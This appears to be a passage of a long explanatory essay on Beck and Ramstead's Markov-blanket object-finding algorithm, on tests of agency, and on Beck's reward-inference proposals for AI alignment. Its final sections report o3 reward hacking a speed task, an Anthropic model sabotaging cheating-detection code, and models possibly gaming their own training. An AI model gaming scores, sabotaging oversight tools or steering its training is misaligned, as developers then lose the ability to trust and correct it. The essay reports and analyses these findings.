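- The macroscopic variables s, b and z evolve by a linear law with added noise. The matrix in that law has zeros wherever the interior and environment would affect each other directly.
- Each element has its own label, which changes from one moment to the next with certain probabilities.
- What an observer measures at an element depends on only one of s, b and z, and the label says which.

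The fitting method is variational Bayesian expectation maximization. It infers the labels using its current estimates of the macroscopic variables and the laws, then infers the macroscopic variables using the new labels, then revises the laws, and repeats. The aim is to lower the free energy, which penalises variables and laws that aren't needed to explain the data. Beck and Ramstead ran the procedure at least ten times on each problem and reported the run with the best score.

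### Four simulated tests

The fuse in the experiment is a model that Beck studied in 2003 with the mathematician V. A. Volpert. The algorithm received the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points and 800 moments, for 200 simulated flames. It labelled the burning zone as the object, with boundaries at the front and back. When one flame went out, its object disappeared. Oddly, the interior variable tracked the heat released, and the environment variable tracked the flame's position. In some runs the algorithm labelled the burnt stretch as the object, but those runs scored worse.

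Newton's cradle is a desk toy in which five hanging balls pass a knock from one end to the other. An earlier algorithm with fixed boundaries always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still balls as the environment, with a boundary that appeared briefly at each collision. The second most common result labelled the still balls as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead say people also see the toy in these two ways.

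The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system in which a single point circles one region for a while, then crosses to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" on the left, "environment" on the right and "boundary" in between. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a change of phase. This labelling also means that an "object" in their sense can be a period of behaviour rather than a separate body.

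The simulated cell came from Particle Lenia, an artificial-life program in which particles attract and repel one another. A random soup gathers into a nucleus and a membrane, which later grows rotating tails. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm treated the membrane as a different object when it changed shape.

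Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk about a related trial in December 2025. In the original version of Lenia, small finned swimmers hit obstacles, lose their shape and then recover it. He wanted to know whether the algorithm would register a swimmer losing and regaining its identity. He said that it "more or less" did, but gave no figures.

In these demonstrations, Beck and Ramstead judged the labels by whether they looked sensible and gave no accuracy score. They say that this version "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Its linear laws treat anything nonlinear as noise, and without fresh data its labels soon drift towards equal probabilities. This is a serious limitation for Beck's larger plan, because a warehouse robot needs to predict where the cat will go as well as notice it.

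### Is the boundary really there?

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that researchers have mistaken a feature of their models for a feature of the world. They call the original statistical tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket".

Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine can fire because a doctor's hammer hits the tendon or because the patient's brain sends a command. In the type of network Pearl studied, a variable's blanket includes its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. The blanket around the brain's command therefore includes the doctor's hammer, even though the hammer isn't part of the patient. A more detailed model that included the tendon and muscle would put the blanket somewhere else.

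Beck and Ramstead largely concede this. They write that a blanket shows only one possible way to divide a system, and that their labels have no special metaphysical standing. A good label helps prediction, as "proton" does for a cluster of smaller particles. This is sensible, but it gives up the stronger claim that the mathematics reveals where an organism ends. The two answers for Newton's cradle illustrate this.

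*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on the debate, argues that to learn what its actions do, a thinker has to distinguish what it caused from what it merely observed, so it needs a model of its own boundary. Better labels alone would not solve this problem for Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, which only observes.

Other critics attack the mathematics. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that researchers had used two non-equivalent definitions of a blanket. The first concerns which variables directly influence which others. The second concerns whether the inside and outside are independent at a given moment, once the blanket's state is known. The wall between two rooms meets only the first. The paper also gives a counterexample to the original lemma behind Friston's claim that the inside of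 such a system appears to perform Bayesian inference.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined simple linear systems with weak interactions. They found that snapshot blankets occur only for a narrow range of parameters. The theory's other conditions require an object and its surroundings to influence each other symmetrically, which is unusual in living things. They also argued that a law about average behaviour may reveal little about any individual. For example, evolution may favour fitness on average, but a biologist can't predict from that what one animal will do next.

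Sakthivadivel's *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replied that these derivations were largely correct but that a version of the theory based on paths should still hold. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which Ramstead co-wrote, argues that blankets are rare in small systems and ubiquitous in large ones. Beck and Ramstead accept that the steady-state theory covers only a restricted class of objects, and they use paths. Using paths deals with the snapshot problem, because independence between paths follows from their three equations. It does not show that real systems obey those equations, because the algorithm imposes the zeros and then finds the best fit.

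The failed lemma matters less to their method, because the researcher's computer does the inference and the flame does not have to infer anything. Their fuse is also a good answer to the critics who said a flame could not have a Markov blanket.

### When is an object an agent?

Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2026 that if an agent is anything that executes a policy, then "a rock is an agent". The rock's input is a push and its output is movement. He thinks a rock and a person differ in degree. A person's internal states keep track of things over much longer periods, and their policy depends much more on context.

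People usually want an agent to plan and reason counterfactually, which means working out what would happen under several possible actions before choosing one. Beck calls this the fundamental feature of an agent, but says that behaviour alone can't prove a system has it. For example, a chess program that searches through possible continuations might play the same moves as one that looks them up in an enormous table, and an observer who saw only the moves couldn't tell which program was which.

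In practice, he would choose the simplest model. If describing the behaviour directly takes a huge number of parameters, and a model that plans needs only about 40, he will call the thing an agent. He says the object-finding algorithm can help because it shows how sophisticated an object's internal states must be to account for what it does. He suggests measuring this with something like transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's past improves predictions of another's future. But he admits that this would only measure how sophisticated a policy is and would not establish that the object plans.

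Beck also insists that an agent must be physical. He would not call a perfect simulation of himself an agent if it ran on a computer, but he would if someone put it in his body. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. In the same conversation, he complains that philosophers draw sharp lines where there are only degrees, yet his physical requirement is a sharp line. His algorithm also treats simulated swimmers as objects, so if an agent is just a sophisticated object, a sophisticated enough simulated swimmer should count as an agent.

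He could appeal to the definition of types, under which an object's type depends on its environment. A simulation with no connection to the world has no policy in that world. But then an agent would need a connection to the world rather than a physical form, and software that sends emails or moves money has that connection.

### Testing the simplest-model rule

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned a similar idea into a calculation. They compare two sets of descriptions. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent pursues a goal and occasionally makes mistakes. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

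P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability that one set of descriptions gives to the behaviour.

They applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device can react only to its last move and the square in front of it. If the triangle crosses open floor, five squares right and then five up, and reaches the red balloon, nothing in front of it explains the turn. Under their formulas, the device descriptions give this path a probability of about 0.000025, while the goal of reaching the red balloon adds about 0.0007 to the corresponding figure for agents. The triangle is therefore about 97 per cent likely to be an agent.

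A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case. The difficult case for Beck is the policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without its search component. "It wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights, so Orseau and colleagues' reasoning supports calling it an agent, whether or not it plans.

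The result also depends on which parts of a model the observer counts. Beck's count of 40 parameters presumably leaves out the rules of chess and the search procedure. Orseau and colleagues warn that if the observer doesn't count an agent's planning machinery, everything may start to look like an agent. They accept that agency is relative to the observer, which fits Beck's talk of "as if" models better than his claim that planning is the fundamental feature.

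### What can behaviour and internals show?

An observer who can set an agent's goals can learn more from its behaviour than Beck's chess example suggests. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover the model from the agent's policy. The observer offers the agent a choice between goals that depend on how often an event happens, and infers the probability the agent assigns to the event from the point at which it switches goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to the conditions named in its title.

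A rock fails this test because nobody can give it a goal. But the theorem does not prove that an agent plans. A vast table listing the right action for every goal would also contain the information, without simulating a future. "World model" is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even an action policy can count as implicitly containing one.

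Beck says the only way to establish that a system plans is to look inside it. Researchers have done this, and the results count against his December 2025 statement that today's algorithms "do not have the capability to do anything other than predict".

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network from the chess program Leela, running it without search. On a set of puzzles, they could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Interfering with the activity linked to that future move also disrupted the network's choice of its next move, so what looked like a plain input–output policy was looking ahead to some extent.

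The evidence from language models is similar. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

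The model chose a rhyme and then wrote towards it. A rhyme is only a few words away, and choosing one is much simpler than comparing the consequences of several actions. Still, training a network to predict the next word does not prevent it from planning, and may encourage planning when that helps it predict.

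## How does Beck propose to align AI agents, and would it work?

Beck wants AI agents to get their goals from people instead of from scores that programmers make up. In December 2025 he suggested that people and machines exchange beliefs until they differ only in values. In January 2026 he suggested inferring a reward function from how people behave now and then changing it a little at a time. The first proposal relies on what people say about themselves, which Beck distrusts. The second runs into the problem the first was meant to solve, which is separating people's beliefs from their values.

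### Ten points for a squirrel

A reward function gives each outcome a numerical score, and the agent acts to get the highest total it can. In chess or Go the score is obvious, because the point is to win. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that in most situations it is not obvious. His example was a self-driving car that has to hit either a squirrel or a cat. Most people would choose the squirrel, so a programmer might score hitting the squirrel at −10 and hitting the cat at −50.

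The order is common sense, but the sizes are arbitrary. With these numbers, the car would run over four squirrels to save one cat. If the programmer had written −20 for the cat, the car would still rightly hit one squirrel rather than one cat, but it would hit the cat to save three squirrels. Beck thinks no theory can determine which numbers are correct, "barring divine intervention", because people's values differ.

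He also thinks hand-written rewards are dangerous, and compares them to wishes granted by a malevolent genie. A powerful system told to end world hunger could do it by killing everyone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a harmless real case, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to get a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course.

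The obvious alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Beck's main argument is that this is harder than it sounds.

### One umbrella, two explanations

People's actions depend on their beliefs as well as their values. Suppose Anna and Ben each rate carrying an umbrella as 1 unit of inconvenience. Anna thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and rates getting wet as 2 units, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected inconvenience of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Ben thinks the chance is only 0.2 but rates getting wet as 8 units, which also gives 1.6. Both take their umbrellas, and an observer couldn't tell from this who thinks rain is more likely and who minds getting wet more.

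An assistant that packs bags for Anna and Ben needs to know how much each of them minds getting wet. If a reliable forecast gives a 0.3 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected loss of 0.6 for Anna and 2.4 for Ben. Anna should leave hers and Ben should take his.

Beck says that belief and value are "fundamentally conflated" when we observe only actions, and that separating them is mathematically impossible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which surveys the methods economists and machine-learning researchers use to separate the two, supports him. For a problem with ten states and two actions, Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns, covering rewards, beliefs and how much the person discounts the future, but complete knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies only ten numbers.

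Researchers get round this by making assumptions or running experiments. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which must be wrong about Anna or Ben. Rawat and Rust also describe a study that worked out what professional tennis players believe about their serves, on the safe assumption that they want to win. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) uses a similar idea. It starts with tasks whose rewards are known, infers how people think their actions affect the world, and then uses those beliefs to work out what they want in new tasks. Researchers can also watch someone in two sufficiently different environments, though this assumes that the person understands how both work. So Beck is right about behaviour on its own, but the problem is less hopeless than he makes it sound.

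### People who are bad at getting what they want

Besides holding false beliefs, people forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into actions. They show that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, Anna could want to get wet but be very bad at planning how to do it.

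Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the wrong answers, although most people would reject that explanation because a simpler one is available. One very simple explanation is that Anna wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. Another is that she values each action for its own sake and always does what she values. Both need little more than a description of what she does, whereas a realistic account of her biases would be long. An explanation can also reverse everything she wants and have her act against those reversed wants, which adds almost nothing to its length. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Still, watching Anna for longer would not help, since they already assume that the observer can predict her perfectly.

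They conclude that an AI needs assumptions about what people want, or how people reason, that it can't get from observation. They also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. That supports Beck's instinct to copy the way people understand one another. But the need for such assumptions also means that an AI could know all of Anna's beliefs and still get her values wrong.

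### Talking until only values are left

Beck's first proposal starts from how two people deal with a disagreement about what to do. Each asks why the other prefers a different action. They exchange the facts behind their predictions, including any that one of them had forgotten or never knew, and see whether they still disagree. Eventually each has a reasonable model of how the other forms beliefs. Beck says any disagreement left at that point must be about values.

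This would work for Anna and Ben. Once both accept the forecast of 0.3, Anna leaves her umbrella at home and Ben takes his, so their actions reflect the difference in their values.

Beck calls self-report the least reliable data in psychology and uses this to argue against grounding AI in language. Yet his belief exchange begins by asking people why they favour an action, which is close to the question that experimental subjects answer so badly. He could avoid this problem by asking people about the world instead of their motives. Anna may not know why she took her umbrella, but she can say how likely she thinks rain is, and an AI can check her answer against the bets she would accept. The AI would then treat what people say as hypotheses to test against their behaviour. Beck didn't spell this out, and it would be harder for beliefs that people can't easily put a number on.

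Some of the mathematics for using known beliefs already exists. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study feedback from people who may misunderstand what an AI did. In a well-known 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only hovered in front of the ball, but people watching the video thought it had succeeded and gave it good marks. If the AI's designers knew what those people believed, they could treat the marks as approval of grasping rather than hovering.

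Lang and Forré assume that a person scores what they see by adding up its features:

feedback = Σ (how much of each feature the person believes is present) × (how much they value it)

Suppose someone gives 5 points to a video in which they believe the robot grasped the ball, and 2 points to one in which they believe it also scratched the table. A scratch must then be worth −3. But if the camera never shows the table and the person always assumes it is fine, their feedback contains no information about scratches, however well the designers know their beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about everything they are shown, taken together, cover all the features that can really occur. The result is theoretical and requires a good model of the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model could supply one, perhaps if prompted to interpret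 things as a typical human would, but they call parts of this idea speculative.

### Prediction without action

In the same interview, Beck and his host, Tim Scarfe, discussed a fallback, which is to use AI only to predict. A person would describe a plan, the AI would say what was likely to happen, and the person would choose. Nobody would have to give the AI any values. Beck objected that people want agents that can act for them, which a pure predictor can't do.

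Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has faced the same objection to his own plan for predictors without goals. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that they would still be useful as guards, because blocking a harmful action only requires predicting how likely it is to cause harm. A predictor could therefore check each step before a less trustworthy agent took it. This would give people some of the automation that Beck wants, although someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

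### Learning from what people already do

In January 2026, Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that the best way to set a reward function was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that people usually choose better options but not always:

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) / σ ) / Σ exp( Q(s, a′) / σ )

Here π(a | s) is the probability that someone in situation *s* takes action *a*, and the sum covers all the actions *a′* open to them. Q is the value of an action, including its expected consequences, and σ sets how random the choices are. The person always takes the best action as σ approaches zero, and chooses almost at random when σ is very large. The same formula describes someone who maximises reward plus σ times the entropy of their choices, where entropy measures how spread out the choices are. The algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the observed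 choices most probable.

If Anna takes her umbrella on 65 per cent of similar mornings and σ is 1, the formula makes taking it worth about 0.6 more than leaving it. Since carrying it costs 1, the expected cost of getting wet must be about 1.6. But that could still be a 0.8 chance of a cost of 2 or a 0.2 chance of a cost of 8. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* explains that earlier versions of the method choose between such possibilities by assuming that people know how the world works. If Anna believes the chance of rain is 0.8 when it is really 0.2, the algorithm will put her cost of getting wet at 8 instead of 2. Beck's second proposal therefore needs something like his first to correct it.

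The method also treats mistakes as random. Someone who eats the office biscuits every day and regrets it every day will look like someone who wants biscuits. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated errors of this kind distort the inference.

Inverse reinforcement learning can still work very well where people know what they are doing. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers applied the method to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. Recommendations based on the results improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But drivers mostly know their roads and choose their own routes, while Beck wants to apply the idea to whole societies.

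### Ten per cent hungry

Beck proposes estimating the current distribution of human actions and outcomes, including how many people go hungry, and deriving a reward function from it. An AI with this reward function should produce roughly the results people produce now. People would then change the desired outcomes slightly, check what happened and repeat.

Beck says this is very like active inference, which represents an agent's goals as a probability distribution over outcomes, with preferred outcomes given higher probability. But an agent can use such a distribution in different ways, and which way it uses matters a great deal for his plan.

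Suppose 10 per cent of people are hungry now, so the preferred distribution P* gives hunger a probability of 0.1. Let *h* be the share who would be hungry under the AI's policy, and Q the distribution of outcomes that policy would produce. One possible objective is to match P* by minimising the divergence KL(Q ‖ P*). The divergence is zero when *h* is 0.1, so an AI with this objective would keep 10 per cent of people hungry.

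Another is to treat the log-probability of each outcome as its reward and maximise the average:

h log 0.1 + (1 − h) log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 − 2.20 h

This is highest when *h* is zero. The AI would try to end hunger completely, and nothing in the formula would stop it from doing so by killing hungry people, so the problem of Beck's malevolent genie would return.

The entropy of the outcomes accounts for the whole difference:

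−KL(Q ‖ P*) = E_Q[ log P* ] + entropy of Q

If the AI weights this entropy by σ, hunger stays at 10 per cent when σ = 1, falls to about 1.2 per cent when σ = 0.5, and disappears when σ = 0. Beck said the AI would achieve the same outcomes as now "on average", so he probably means it to match the current distribution. Active inference usually scores plans partly by the same divergence. But Beck skipped the step from the distribution to the reward function, saying "there's some math involved".

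Beck's small changes to the target will have small effects only if the AI matches the target. If people lower it from 10 to 9 per cent, an AI that matches it will aim for 9 per cent, but one that maximises log-probability will keep aiming for zero, as it did before.

### What would the small changes start from?

Matching has an advantage over a command to end hunger. If the target also includes things like the size of the population and the number of violent deaths, the AI has a reason to keep those where they are. Reducing hunger by one point through mass murder would move them far from the target.

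The disadvantage is that the AI would treat present conditions as a goal. If its target for hunger were 10 per cent and a good harvest cut the rate to 8, the AI would have a reason to push it back up. People may go hungry because they are poor or live in a war zone, not because humanity prefers it, and the distribution of outcomes doesn't show which outcomes people chose and which they couldn't avoid. Even people's choices can reflect false beliefs, as Anna's do.

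Unfamiliar situations cause a different problem. Rawat and Rust show that an analyst can always reproduce someone's behaviour perfectly by using the log-probability of each action as its reward. But this reward depends on the environment in which the behaviour was observed. If a commuter drives over the same bridge every morning, for example, the log-probability reward makes crossing the bridge valuable in itself. A machine that used this reward might still head for the bridge after the commuter's office had moved to the near side of the river. Outcomes that have never happened are harder still. A world without malaria has a frequency of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a literal version of the scheme would treat the end of malaria as infinitely bad. Someone would have to assign probabilities to new outcomes by hand, so the scheme would again depend on made-up numbers.

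Somebody also has to choose each change. Beck says "you" perturb the distribution, but farmers, governments and hungry people would want different changes, and he offers no way to decide between them. People can check the results only if they understand what the AI did, and the people who watched the robot hand did not. Some harms take years to appear, and by then the AI may have gone through many more small changes.

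Beck fears a future in which people are only "reward function selectors", who sit around approving or rejecting what machines produce, but his safest method of alignment gives them more or less that job.

### Which risks worry him

Beck calls himself a techno-optimist. He compares AI to the tractor, which freed most people from farm work to do things they found more interesting, and he expects people to stay too curious to hand all their thinking to machines. He worries about passivity, and even more about malicious people, such as someone who builds a virus that takes down the internet. When Scarfe asked how policymakers should make sense of the warnings about AI, Beck began his answer by saying the subject was well outside his expertise.

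Beck said he doesn't worry much about AI going rogue, because people specify its goals and will keep it under review. Algorithms, he said, "simply do what they are told". If a system ends hunger by killing everyone, he blames the person who gave it such a careless goal. But blame doesn't make the disaster less likely, and Beck himself argues that specifying goals well is extremely hard. A disaster could also happen without a malicious person, as in his example of an automated laboratory that might decide that the most informative experiment was to set off a nuclear weapon.

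Evidence from real systems weakens his reassurance. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the evaluator METR reports that it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster program. The model instead found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. METR later asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Training had rewarded high scores, so in one sense o3 did what it was told, but it did not do what the user asked, which is the sense that matters for safety.

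Researchers at Anthropic went further in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it tried to sabotage software for detecting cheating in 12 per cent of trials, although nobody had trained it to do that. The researchers had chosen tasks they knew were vulnerable, and they found ways to prevent most of the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. Still, the model had learned more from its training than the objective people wrote down.

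Beck's argument also assumes that people set the goals and the system only pursues them. A model that can reason about its own training might behave strategically during it, and so influence which goals it ends up with. It might do this to protect goals its developers wanted, but it could use the same reasoning to preserve bad ones.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, is far more worried about rogue AI than Beck is, and has publicly given a substantial probability to an AI takeover. He has long been concerned that training rewards AI systems for what people can measure instead of what people want. His forecast is one expert's opinion, but he starts from the same weakness in reward functions that Beck describes and reaches the opposite conclusion about rogue AI.

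Beck's worry about malicious people has firmer support. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number of cyberattacks and make them more damaging over the following two years. It also expected AI to make hacking easier for criminals with little skill.
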